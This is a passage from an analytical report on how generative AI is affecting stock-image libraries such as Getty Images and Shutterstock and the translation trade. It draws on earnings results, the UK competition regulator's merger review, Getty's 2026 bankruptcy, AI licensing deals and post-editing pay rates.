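Getty Images chief executive Craig Peters told investors that corporate and media customers, who bring in 75% of revenue, were spending more, but that there were declines at iStock and among agencies (The Motley Fool, *Getty Images (GETY) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

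| Getty Images, second quarter of 2026 | Main buyers | Revenue compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial images | Newsrooms, broadcasters, sponsors | +9.2% |
| Premium Access | Large companies, media groups | +5.5% |
| All creative images | All of Getty's markets | −2.6% |
| Agency business | Advertising agencies | −13% |
| iStock | Small businesses, individuals | Fell (no figure given) |
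| Unsplash+, a subscription | Individual creators | More than +15% |

Premium Access covers both creative and editorial images, and Getty divides the subscription revenue between the two according to what customers download. That quarter, customers downloaded more news and sport, partly because of the football World Cup. Finance chief Jennifer Leyden said this shift had taken about 3.8 percentage points off creative growth and added about 5.5 points to editorial growth. Without it, editorial revenue would have grown by about 3.7%, and creative revenue would have risen by about 1.2% instead of falling.

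Creative sales to large companies must therefore have grown, since they made up for the declines at iStock and among agencies. That growth and the decline at iStock fit the claim that cheap work goes first, but two other results do not. Unsplash+, which serves people with small budgets, grew faster than Premium Access, and the agencies were buying some of the most expensive pictures Getty sells.

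Agency revenue had already fallen by 10% in the second quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Getty Images Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Together the two falls left it about 22% below its level in the second quarter of 2024. The high stakes of a national advertising campaign should protect image licences for it from automation.

Peters blamed the fall in sales on long-term decline in the agency business, mergers between agencies and a business model that rewards them for producing images themselves, including with AI. An agency can presumably bill its client for work its own staff do, whereas a licence fee goes to Getty. If so, agencies have a reason to use AI regardless of what a licence costs. But Peters didn't say how much of the fall AI had caused, and the mergers would have reduced sales even without it.

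Getty Images' editorial revenue fell in the third quarter of 2025, while its revenue from annual subscriptions rose 11.2%, according to Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Q3* (2025). The comparison quarter in 2024 included the Paris Olympics and a US presidential campaign. Much of the change in editorial sales comes from the timing of such events, so a forecaster who wants to know whether AI is affecting news photography should compare years with similar events.

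Peters said AI was mainly affecting iStock customers who care about price and not much about quality. He added that iStock was better protected than its rivals because 70% of its revenue comes from exclusive premium images. He was addressing investors while Getty was looking for money, so he had good reason to present the premium business as safe. Still, Getty's results for the quarter are consistent with his description.

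### Customers who never reach the website

AI caused some of iStock's losses by reducing visits to its site, rather than by leading customers to replace photographs with generated ones. Peters said that search engines were sending iStock fewer visitors because of their AI-generated answers. Those answers also reduced visits from the affiliate sites that refer customers to iStock. A café owner who would have licensed a $10 picture for a menu may never see iStock's page, and might use a phone photograph or no picture instead.

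This loss is concentrated at the cheap end because iStock relies on search engines to bring in customers. Occasional buyers start with a search, while a broadcaster with an annual contract goes straight to Getty's website. If premium buyers also came through search, Getty would presumably be losing them too. The price itself didn't cause this early loss in cheap work.

Getty's count of annual subscribers is a poor guide to AI's effect because the company stopped offering free trials on iStock in June 2025. Getty Images reported that the count fell from 321,000 to 240,000 in a year, but many of the missing subscribers were people it had decided not to recruit. The share of revenue that Getty kept from existing annual subscribers from one year to the next is more informative. It fell from 93.4% to 88.4%, although Leyden attributed part of that drop to the end of the trials and to the timing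 of a few large renewals. Among Premium Access customers, the share was nearly 100%.

Annual contracts also delay any loss of revenue. A company that decided in March 2026 to replace half its stock pictures with AI might keep paying Getty until its subscription ended in December. Demand for the premium lines could therefore be falling before revenue does, and the decline would appear first in downloads.

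### Shutterstock's losses

Shutterstock depends much more than Getty on inexpensive subscriptions, and its sales have fallen much further. In the second quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's content revenue fell by 17% to $165.7 million, while Getty's creative revenue fell by 2.6%. Shutterstock (2026) attributed its decline mainly to difficulty attracting new customers, which resembles iStock's problem.

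The decline then steepened. Third-quarter content revenue fell 19% from a year earlier, to $158.1 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Paid downloads also fell 19%, from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. Total revenue fell by a third because sales of data and other services, including deals with AI developers, collapsed as well.

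| Shutterstock subscribers | Number | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1,105,000 | |
| September 2025 | 1,060,000 | −4% |
| September 2026 | 890,000 | −16% |

The two earlier counts come from Shutterstock (2025). The company lost 61,000 subscribers in the three months to September 2026, more than in the whole year to September 2025.

Shutterstock's losses came almost entirely from lower volume, not lower prices. Content revenue per paid download was about $1.75 in the third quarters of both 2025 and 2026. If AI had made customers unwilling to pay the old price, this figure should have fallen. The average might have held up because the lowest-paying customers left. Average revenue per customer rose from $254 to $292 between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which fits that explanation.

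The margins that gave Shutterstock room to defend its market are also shrinking. Its adjusted EBITDA fell from 29% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 24% in the third. It also wrote down goodwill, the amount it had paid for acquired companies beyond the value of their identifiable assets, by $203.3 million. Companies write down goodwill when they expect less income from a business than they once did. Shutterstock had taken a charge of $163.4 million after tax the quarter before.

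Getty's and Shutterstock's results together support the idea that cheap tiers lose a larger share of their sales. They provide weaker evidence that cheap tiers lose sales first, because Getty's agency business was already shrinking by 10% a year when Shutterstock had lost only 4% of its subscribers. Two years of accounts also can't show whether Premium Access sales will fall later.

The platform Goldberg and Lam studied sold more images after it accepted AI pictures, whereas Shutterstock's downloads have fallen by almost a fifth. Timing may explain the difference. In 2023, customers who wanted an AI picture might still have preferred one that an artist had prompted, chosen and tagged. Today's image generators take much less skill to use, so those customers have less reason to go to a stock library.

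### What buyers told the competition regulator

Britain's CMA had to decide whether customers could turn to AI if Getty bought Shutterstock and raised prices. Its May 2026 final report is the best evidence on where buyers see substitutes, because the regulator questioned customers and read the companies' internal documents.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that generative AI could compete with stock images. A "material proportion" of customers already used some pictures that AI had made or modified. In a survey the CMA commissioned, a quarter of customers expected their use of generative AI to increase considerably within two years. Rival sellers also described rapidly growing use in their internal documents. The CMA expected large AI companies to compete increasingly with Getty and Shutterstock, even though they sell no ready-made photographs. Adobe and, to a lesser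 extent, the design company Canva added to the competition.

The survey covered Getty's and Shutterstock's existing customers, so it would have left out anyone who had already replaced both libraries with AI, and it probably understates how many buyers have switched. Customers' predictions of what they will buy are also less reliable than records of what they bought.

Regulators usually measure substitution with diversion ratios. If 100 customers would leave Shutterstock after a price rise and 30 of them would go to Getty, the diversion ratio from Shutterstock to Getty is 30%. The CMA's summary of its report gives no diversion ratios, but it states that iStock and Shutterstock compete particularly closely and that a material proportion of customers also switch between Shutterstock and the more expensive Getty Images collection.

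If some buyers accept Shutterstock as a substitute for Getty's premium creative pictures, and some accept AI as a substitute for Shutterstock, losses to AI could spread to the premium collection. But these may be different buyers, in which case the losses would stop at Shutterstock. Diversion ratios from Getty's premium collection to AI tools would show which is true.

For editorial images, the CMA found few alternatives. Customers said they occasionally used social media, for instance when a story was breaking, but had doubts about its authenticity, quality and licensing. Only three newswires offered serious competition besides Shutterstock: the Associated Press, Reuters and PA Media with its picture library Alamy. The merged company would have had about half of the British market or more. The CMA doesn't list generative AI among the alternatives for editorial customers, which fits the argument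 that these customers are buying proof that something happened.

So in the regulator's evidence, the barrier to AI lies between editorial and stock images. The regulator didn't find a similar barrier between cheap and premium stock, although their difference in price would suggest one.

### How much of Getty's bankruptcy was due to AI?

The CMA would have allowed the merger if the companies had sold all of Shutterstock's editorial business. Getty's board decided against the sale on 30 June 2026, and the company ended the merger agreement a week later. Peters said Getty had spent more than 18 months and over $100 million on the attempt.

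By then Getty was short of cash. It owed $2.1 billion at the end of June, including $628.4 million borrowed for the merger. It had set that money aside and repaid it in July, leaving about $1.5 billion of debt. In April it had paid $110.9 million after losing a lawsuit to former holders of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Insurers reimbursed $31.5 million.

Getty reported spending $122.6 million more cash than it generated in the second quarter. Leyden calculated that the shortfall would have been only $4.5 million without the lawsuit and the merger. Adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending was $48.4 million, and interest unrelated to the merger took $43.0 million of that. The remaining $5.4 million meant that Getty could just about pay its ordinary interest, but not a large court judgment as well.

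AI's direct contribution was small by comparison. Creative revenue fell by $3.4 million from the same quarter a year earlier. Even if AI caused the entire decline, that was about 3% of the payment to the warrant holders. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, also identifies debt and legal bills as the main causes, with AI eroding margins as well.

A comparison with the previous year probably understates AI's effect, though. Creative sales might have grown without image generators, and a one-year comparison leaves out sales already lost since 2022. Lenders may also have charged Getty more interest because they expected it to lose customers to AI. Some of its unsecured notes paid 14%, but no published figure shows how much of that rate was due to AI rather than the ordinary risk of lending to a company with so much debt.

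Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 21 October with a plan its main creditors had already agreed to support. The plan would cancel all 421 million shares and give the Getty family and the investment company Koch full control, according to Rijo's *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Getty Images files prepackaged Chapter 11* (2026) reports that existing shareholders would receive nothing and that Getty had arranged a $143 million loan to keep operating in the meantime.

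As of early December 2026, the court has not ruled on Getty's restructuring plan, so nothing has changed for Getty's customers or for the evidence on AI. EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026) reported that creditors had until 30 November to vote. The hearing is on 14 December. Approval would reduce Getty's interest bill but wouldn't restore iStock's search traffic or the agencies' orders.

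Getty Images' new owners promised up to $533 million, according to the company's *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026). This suggests they have confidence in the premium business, since investors who expected AI to take Getty's enterprise customers within a few years would be unlikely to offer that much. But the family may have other reasons for wanting to keep the company, and both investors may consider the price low.

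The bankruptcy is therefore not evidence that automation has reached premium images, because a company that has borrowed too much can go bankrupt even while its premium sales grow. Conversely, Shutterstock has avoided bankruptcy although its sales fell much faster.

### When prices are free to fall

Stock libraries set one price for thousands of pictures, so competition from AI first appears as fewer sales. Artists who work on commission can cut their prices instead. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a leading Chinese platform where clients outsource artwork. It uses the leak of a capable image generator as a natural experiment, because neither clients nor artists could have prepared for it.

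They reported that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentage changes. If clients paid 36% of the old price for 221% as many orders, revenue would fall by 20%.

The figures are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, since −0.64 and 1.21 add up to 0.57. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have made the same mistake that appears in Goldberg and Lam's introduction. If so, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled, and revenue grew by about 75%.

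On either reading of the price and order figures, clients bought far more artwork once it became cheaper. Under the weak-bundle model, workers' total pay can rise in this case. Price alone is also an unreliable early sign of loss, because a forecaster who saw only the fall in prices would conclude that the market was collapsing.

Higher revenue on the platform doesn't mean that each artist earned more, because newcomers using AI could have taken most of the extra orders. A lower average price also doesn't mean that premium commissions became cheaper. Suppose clients used to order 100 pictures at $100 each and now also order 200 at $20 each. The average price falls from $100 to about $47, even though no artist has cut prices.

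Stock libraries may be moving in the same direction. Shutterstock's paid downloads fell in the quarter when its unlimited subscription went on sale. The subscription should have raised downloads if demand for stock pictures responded to price as strongly as demand for commissioned artwork did. However, one quarter is too short to judge its effect, and downloads might have fallen further without it.

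### Which comparison would show a climb

Getty could run the most useful test inside iStock, which sells exclusive premium pictures and ordinary ones on the same website. Both depend on the same search engines, so a fall in traffic should affect them about equally. If the ordinary pictures lost a larger share of their sales after each improvement in image generators, customers would probably be replacing those pictures with AI. If the exclusive pictures followed a year or two later, that would be direct evidence that automation was moving from ordinary to premium pictures. The test would require monthly sales for each collection going back to 2022, before the generators became popular.

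Agency licences need a different comparison. Researchers could track how much each agency spends over time on licences, its own photographers and AI tools, leaving out agencies that merged. They could also sort licences by campaign size. If, among licences at the same price, those for small campaigns disappeared first, the order would depend on the cost of failure, as the buyer's formula implies.

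Adobe may have the best records, because it sells both stock pictures and an image generator, Firefly. It could check whether subscribers who start using Firefly license fewer pictures, and which kinds they give up. Its records would miss customers who generate pictures with a competitor's tool. The CMA's survey included buyers regardless of which tool they used, so repeating it in 2028, with separate diversion ratios for premium and ordinary collections, would help fill that gap. It would also show whether the quarter of customers who expected to use much more AI had done so.

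## Selling image archives to AI developers

Shutterstock's revenue was $86.2 million lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Of that decline, $49.9 million came from a line of business that includes licensing whole archives to AI developers. Whether this part of the decline is related to AI replacing photographs depends on what the developers were paying for.

### Training rights and display rights

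A training licence lets a developer copy an archive and use it to build a model. The developer usually also wants the metadata (captions and keywords), from which the model learns to connect words with pictures. A display licence lets the developer show the original photographs in a product such as a chatbot, much as a newspaper licenses a photograph to print it.

OpenAI licensed Shutterstock's pictures in 2021 to train its image generator DALL-E, and in 2023 the two companies signed a new six-year agreement. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple had also made deals with Shutterstock in the months after ChatGPT's release, initially for $25 million to $50 million each. Another library, Freepik, told Reuters it had licensed most of its archive to two technology companies for 2 to 4 cents a picture.

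Getty has focused more on letting AI companies display its images. In October 2025, it announced a multi-year agreement that lets the AI search company Perplexity show its creative and editorial pictures with a credit and a link to the source (Getty Images, 2025). It made a similar agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 (Fielding, 2026), and its shares rose by as much as 108% on the news (Ingham, 2026). Four months later Getty was in bankruptcy, so the jump was a poor guide to how much the deal could help its finances.

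Developers also order new material. Getty Images (2025) told investors that one business had used its network of photographers to create custom training pictures.

### What photographers receive

Shutterstock set up a Contributor Fund in 2022 to share the income from training deals. Each photographer's payment depends on how much of their work is in the datasets that developers buy.

Suppose a developer pays $25 million for 250 million pictures, or 10 cents each, and the library passes on 30% to photographers. A photographer with 5,000 pictures in the dataset would receive $150, and one with 50 excellent pictures would receive $1.50. The photographer's fee of 3 cents a picture is less than a third of the 10 cents Shutterstock pays for a single download, though it also covers pictures nobody has ever downloaded.

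Sharing payments by volume favours photographers with large, generic portfolios, even if their work is the easiest for an image generator to replace. It also makes the payment a poor measure of what they lose. For example, a photographer might receive $150 once and then lose $500 a year in download income.

Shutterstock owed its contributors $105.0 million in royalties at the end of September 2025, up from $81.1 million nine months earlier. Some of the increase may have been their share of data deals, but the figure covers royalties on all sales. It is also unclear how much of the money from display deals reaches photographers. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) lists the fair treatment of artists among the issues raised by Getty's agreement with OpenAI.

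### Why a signed contract can look like a boom and a bust

When a library hands over an existing archive at the start of a multi-year licence, it generally counts the fee for that archive as revenue immediately, even if the developer pays in instalments. It counts the fee for later additions as it delivers them.

Suppose a library earns $10 million a quarter from other services and then signs a three-year licence for $36 million. The table compares the same quarter in successive years, with the year-on-year change in brackets.

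| Illustrative revenue | Fee spread over three years | Whole fee counted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Year before signing | $10m | $10m |
| Quarter of signing | $13m (+30%) | $46m (+360%) |
| One year later | $13m (0%) | $10m (−78%) |
| Three years later, if the developer doesn't renew | $10m (−23%) | $10m (0%) |

If a seller counts the whole fee at the start, its revenue falls sharply a year after signing even though the developer is still a customer, and doesn't change when the developer leaves.

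Getty's accounts provide a real example of the same effect. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it signed two multi-year agreements worth about $65 million in total and booked about $40 million of that as revenue in the same quarter, according to *Getty Images (GETY) Q4 2025 Earnings Transcript*. It expected to book about $15 million more in 2026, leaving roughly $10 million for later years. Revenue for the quarter rose by 14.1%, but without the $40 million it would have fallen by about 2%.

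Getty Images (2026) reported record revenue of $981.3 million for 2025, up 4.5%. Without the early booking of revenue from two agreements, growth would have been about 0.2%. Getty forecast that its 2026 revenue would change by between −3.4% and +0.6%. Excluding the two agreements from both years, the range is −0.9% to +3.4%, so most of the expected weakness came from the accounting.

### Shutterstock's fall

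Shutterstock's deals with AI developers are part of a business line called Data, Distribution and Services, which also includes advertising and custom production. According to the company's annual report, revenue from this line grew from $137.3 million in 2023 to $175.3 million in 2024 and $203.3 million in 2025. Growth had stopped by the last quarter of 2025.

| Data, Distribution and Services | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Total for the latest four quarters |
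|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $65.7m | +40% | $210.4m |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $30.7m | −19% | $203.3m |
| First quarter of 2026 | $21.0m | −47% | $184.6m |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $56.1m | −16% | $173.5m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $15.8m | −76% | $123.6m |

Shutterstock has used timing to explain both good and bad quarters. In 2025, it said that the timing of data deals had helped its third-quarter revenue. In August 2026, when the line was down 16%, it said that data revenue could vary from quarter to quarter with the delivery of metadata. Investors have had little opportunity to question managers about this. The company cancelled its call for the second quarter, and AiSeek's *Shutterstock appoints founder Jon Oringer CEO and Hichame Assi president and COO* (2026) reported that it had cancelled the third-quarter call too.

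Timing explains part of the 76% drop, since the comparison quarter was unusually strong. But a delivery delayed by a few months should barely change the four-quarter total, which fell by 41% in a year and is now lower than the line's revenue in 2023.

Shutterstock also began 2026 with only about $35.3 million of signed but undelivered work, mostly data, which it expected to count as revenue over five years. That is about a sixth of what the data line earned in 2025 alone. The figure may leave out some short contracts, but it suggests that most of the line's 2026 revenue had to come from new orders.

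Some of the earlier growth was also less secure than it appeared, because certain data customers could cancel. At the end of 2024, Shutterstock had set aside $13.0 million for refunds to them. A year later the reserve was empty. Shutterstock had recognized $5.0 million of it as revenue, equivalent to 18% of the line's growth in 2025, although the contracts were signed earlier. The other $8.0 million may have been refunded to customers who cancelled.

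### Will developers buy again?

Licence fees don't measure how much of the image libraries' market AI has taken. If they did, developers would pay more at each renewal as more customers switched to AI, but Shutterstock has been losing both licence fees and customers. OpenAI also bought its first licence in 2021, before the public could use DALL-E, so the fee could not have reflected customers switching to it. The archive probably helped OpenAI build a competitor to Shutterstock, so the deal is a possible cause of later substitution.

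The deals could instead be one-off sales of existing data. A developer that already holds 250 million pictures has little reason to pay for them again, so renewals should be much smaller than the original contracts and cover mainly new uploads. This would explain why Shutterstock's revenue fell so far over four quarters and why it had so little undelivered work. Uploads may also shrink if artists leave, as they did on the platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, leaving less to sell at the next renewal.

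OpenAI's return to Shutterstock in 2023 is evidence against this explanation. A licence may also expire before a developer trains its next model, forcing it to pay again for the same pictures. But OpenAI's six-year agreement runs until 2029, so it will be some time before a renewal could show whether this happens. Shutterstock said in February 2026 that it would invest in creating and enriching data for AI developers as well as selling its existing stock. It would have less need to do this if it expected developers to keep paying for the same archive.

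Image archives could more plausibly build a lasting second business by selling display rights than by selling training rights. A search engine that shows news pictures needs new ones every day, so Perplexity and OpenAI should renew at similar prices for as long as their users want the pictures. Getty Images' chief executive, Craig Peters, said such deals were closer to the company's traditional licensing business than training deals were.

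Display deals also have firmer legal protection than training deals. Developers pay for training rights partly to avoid being sued, and Getty's British case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, did little to increase that risk. Getty won on its trademarks but dropped its claim about training during the trial and lost another on secondary copyright infringement. A developer that shows users a Getty photograph has a much weaker argument for not needing permission than one that only trains on it.

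Video may be holding up better than still pictures. Griffith (2026), in *CuriosityStream Shares Jump 25% as AI Licensing Drives Q3 Profit*, reported that AI licensing revenue at CuriosityStream, a streaming service for factual programmes, rose by 35% in the same quarter that Shutterstock's line collapsed. AI developers are therefore still buying some archives. But one quarter's growth could come from a single contract whose revenue was booked at the start, as Getty's did.

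Bulk training deals seem to be one-off sales. Display deals are more likely to last, but they may still be small. Before it signed the two large agreements, Getty expected deals that included AI rights to bring in 2 to 3% of its 2025 revenue. Even 3% would have been about $29 million, too little to replace its ordinary licence sales.

### Cheap archives for training, news pictures for display

According to Yahoo Finance's *Getty Images Holdings, Inc. Q4 2025 Earnings Call Summary*, Getty's two large agreements of late 2025 were with a major social media platform and a large AI company. The summary presents them as evidence of demand for premium and editorial content. StockStory's *GETY Q4 Deep Dive* quotes Peters as saying that creative and editorial pictures both mattered to the social media deal. He also pointed to the relevance of Getty's content in large language models.

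Getty mainly sells premium and editorial pictures, so its deals alone can't show whether AI developers prefer them. Shutterstock's deals have the same limitation for bulk images. OpenAI's deals are more informative because it has licensed images from both. It licensed Shutterstock's inexpensive archive to train a model and Getty's more expensive one to show to users.

An image generator needs millions of varied examples, so no single picture matters much, but a chatbot answering a question about last night's match needs a photograph of that match. Proof of origin therefore protects editorial work in this market too. The bulk deals also show that a picture can be worth something as training data even when hardly anyone wants to license it on its own. Neither kind of deal shows whether small customers, such as a café owner who used to license a $10 picture, have stopped buying.

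### Separating licence fees from lost customers

Fees from AI developers can hide or exaggerate the extent to which AI is replacing stock images. Shutterstock's total revenue rose by 6% in 2025, helped by data deals and a full year of sales from Envato, a library it bought in 2024. Excluding Envato, content sales were already weak. In the third quarter of 2026, the fall in total revenue exaggerated this replacement, because 58% of the fall came from the revenue line that includes data deals.

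The fees also count toward Shutterstock's average revenue per customer, which the company calculates from its total revenue. About $56 of the $292 it reported in mid-2026 came from data, distribution and services. Some of the rise in that average may therefore be due to a few AI developers, which makes it weaker evidence that the cheapest subscribers were leaving. Paid downloads are a better measure because Shutterstock excludes data deals from the count.

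Licensing deals provide almost no evidence of substitution. Most of the money comes from technology companies that were never major buyers of stock pictures, so their spending doesn't replace anyone's purchase. A deal would be direct evidence if the buyer had been an ordinary customer, such as a retailer that cancelled its picture subscription and paid for training rights to build its own generator.

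## Translation: what happens when translators become checkers

A generated picture replaces a photograph outright, but a machine translation often goes to a translator, who corrects it for less than a full translation would pay. A contract that used to pay 20 cents a word may still go to the same specialist at 10 cents, so a count of jobs would show no change. The question in translation is therefore whether premium work survives intact or becomes lower-paid checking.

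### Jobs that never appeared

Translators have competed with free software for longer than writers or photographers have. Google Translate launched in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two Oxford researchers, studied 695 local labour markets across the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people took up the service faster. In his essay *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs appeared between 2010 and 2023 than he would otherwise have expected.

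The comparison could mislead if something else affected both app use and jobs. In a city that attracts many migrants, people may search for Google Translate more often and hospitals may hire more interpreters, which would hide part of the loss. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore added an instrumental variable, which is something that makes people in some areas use the software more but has no separate effect on translators' jobs. If, to take an invented case, the app had reached one phone network a year before the rest, researchers could predict each area's use from that network's local market share, then check whether translator employment was lower where predicted use was higher. Migration would distort the result only if migrants also favoured that network. The instrument Llanos-Paredes and Frey actually used gave the same negative relationship. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat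 the calculation where the software should have had no effect.

US jobs for translators and interpreters still rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, which Michigan Public (2024) cited as evidence that plenty of work remained. Both findings can be true, because the 28,000 are jobs that employers would have added on top of that growth. But growth slowed sharply around 2010, and the number of translators has fallen markedly in the last five years, according to the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026). Translators and interpreters' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is consistently below the national average for the first time. The combined figures probably understate the decline for document translators, because interpreters work in courtrooms and hospitals, where text translation tools are of little use.

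Data on job vacancies were more encouraging. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), a press release from Lightcast, which supplied the data, reports that translation apps hadn't reduced the number of postings, although more of them asked for AI skills. But a steady number of vacancies doesn't show how many there would have been without the apps. Agencies also give much of their work to freelancers without advertising a vacancy.

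Llanos-Paredes and Frey found lower demand for foreign languages in other occupations too. In areas with heavy use of machine translation, fewer job advertisements listed Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German skills. The fall was smaller in IT and engineering. Some employers had apparently stopped paying for a language as an extra skill in jobs such as sales. That work never had a per-word price, so its loss would not show up in a study of translators' rates.

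### Routine text in 2016, slogans in 2022

The best evidence that automation moves from commodity work to higher-value work comes from *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, in which Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used transactions on a large online labour platform to study Google's switch to neural machine translation in 2016 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They separated ordinary translation from transcreation, in which the translator adapts a slogan or a joke so that it works in another culture.

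Google's new system reduced demand for ordinary translation by an economically meaningful amount but had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both by more than Google's system did, and the two reductions were closer in size.

A forecaster in 2017 who expected automation to spread from routine to creative translation would have been right, but could not have predicted the date from the data available then. The spread came with ChatGPT, which could translate, as Google's system did, but could also rewrite, explain and offer ten versions of a slogan. Buyers then cut back on routine and creative translation at the same time, so a new fall in routine work could not have served as a warning.

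The two categories differ in the type of task. Transcreation tends to cost more, but there are exceptions, since a small shop's slogan may earn a translator less than a long manual. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automation moves from routine to creative work than that it moves from cheap to expensive work.

### Translators and web developers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) asked why ChatGPT hurt some freelancers and helped others. They matched translators, and separately web developers, with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings. According to a 2023 version of the paper, translators' jobs fell by 9.0% and their earnings by 29.7% relative to the designers' in the first ten months of 2023, while web developers' jobs rose by 6.4% and their earnings by 66.5%.

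The estimated fall in earnings depends on whether they are measured in dollars or cents. Translators had no translation job in about four months out of five, and Qiao and colleagues kept those months in the data, so they must have added something to each amount, presumably one dollar, before taking logarithms. Losing a $300 job then counts as a fall of 5.7 on the log scale. If that happened in about 6 of every 100 months, it would account for the whole reported loss of 29.7%. Measured in cents, the same losses would be about 47%. Translation's share of all the jobs a person accepted in a month doesn't have this problem. It fell by 5.7 percentage points, and it averaged only about 17% among the translators in the data, so the damage was serious whatever the exact percentage loss in earnings.

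Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which AI does two things at once. It lowers a freelancer's costs and shrinks the market that freelancers share. In the textbook version of such a model, each of *n* competing freelancers makes a profit of

**((a − c) / (n + 1))²**

where *a* is the most that any client would pay and *c* is the cost of doing a job. Take nine freelancers, with *a* at 100 and *c* at 40. Each makes 36. An early AI tool cuts *c* to 20 and *a* to 90, and the profit rises to 49. A better tool cuts *c* to 15 and *a* to 60, and it falls to about 20. Costs can't fall below zero, while clients' willingness to pay a person can keep falling, so a helpful tool can become a harmful one as it improves. Qiao and colleagues call the turning point an inflection point. Between ChatGPT's first version and GPT-4, they found markets that went from gaining to losing and none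 that went the other way.

On this account, translators had passed the turning point by 2023 and web developers hadn't. Web development then lost the most share on Upwork between 2025 and 2026, which fits the model, although some of that work may have become app development. Translators kept losing work. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times, which cites Oxford's Online Labour Index. That figure has no comparison group, so some of the fall may have other causes.

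Experienced translators were more likely than newer ones to leave the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied. They may have lost more work, as the theory of skill compression predicts, or they may have had better places to go. Translators gave another explanation when they told the Financial Times that many experienced people refuse to correct machine drafts, and less experienced people take the jobs.

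### How post-editing works

Post-editing usually goes through an agency, which stands between the client and a freelancer.

1. The agency loads the document into translation software, which splits it into sentences.
2. The software looks for each sentence in a translation memory, a database of earlier translations. Agencies usually pay less for sentences that match.
3. A machine translation system drafts the remaining sentences.
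4. The translator reads each sentence next to its draft and accepts, corrects or rewrites it.
5. The agency may ask a second person to revise the result. In many cases, as Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* describes, the corrections also go into training the system, so the translator is helping to reduce the need for the next correction.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds, because errors can be easy to miss in a fluent draft. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking was "two or three times harder than pure translation work" and paid half as much.

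Suppose a translator charges $0.20 a word and translates 400 words an hour, earning $80 an hour. If an agency offers $0.10 a word for post-editing, the translator has to finish 800 words an hour to earn the same amount.

Whether that is possible depends on the draft. Let *p* be the post-editing rate as a share of the full rate, and *k* the time needed to check a sentence as a share of the time needed to translate it. If rewriting a bad sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch, hourly pay stays the same when

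**share of sentences rewritten = p − k**

If checking a machine translation takes a third as long as translating from scratch, a translator paid half the usual rate can rewrite one sentence in six without earning less per hour. If the draft needs more rewriting than that, the translator either earns less per hour or checks less carefully.

### What translators get for it

Discounts for post-editing vary widely, and so does the quality of the figures. The most careful figures come from Belgium, where Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, collected 176 usable responses from freelancers between June and August 2024. For English into French, agencies paid an average of €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing.

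Only 12 people reported each of those two rates, so the averages are rough. Girletti and Lefer recruited through a professional association and their own social media, so established translators are probably overrepresented in the sample. Half the sample didn't offer post-editing, some because it paid too little, so the €0.05 comes from people willing to accept it. Agencies also applied translation-memory discounts in 80% of the post-editing arrangements, so the average payment per word was lower still.

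A 2025 survey by GTS Translation, a translation company, found smaller discounts, mostly 10 to 30%, with some up to 50%. The company questioned hundreds of freelancers worldwide, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*. GTS buys post-editing, so it has an interest in making modest discounts look normal. It also asked translators what they offer, whereas the Belgian respondents reported what agencies paid. Even so, only 12% of its respondents called machine output high quality, and 66% said it needed significant editing.

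The evidence for dollar rates is poorer. A mailing-list post, *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (Hult, 2026), passes on a Boing Boing summary that gives rates of $0.05 to $0.15 a word for post-editing and $0.15 to $0.30 for translation. The summary puts post-editing at 50 to 70% of the old rate, but its ranges work out to between a third and a half. It gives no sample, so it is only a rough check that $0.20 is a realistic price.

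| Rate | Post-editing pay as a share of the full rate | Speed needed to keep hourly pay | Sentences the translator can afford to rewrite, if checking takes a third as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTS Translation, 30% discount | 70% | 1.4 times | 37% |
| Belgian agencies, English to French | 56% | 1.8 times | 22% |
| Worked example | 50% | 2 times | 17% |
| One subtitling agency | 30% | 3.3 times | None |

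The last row comes from Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech. He told the Financial Times that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Under the assumption in the table, he couldn't earn his old hourly pay even if every line of the draft were perfect, because checking alone would take too long at the new rate.

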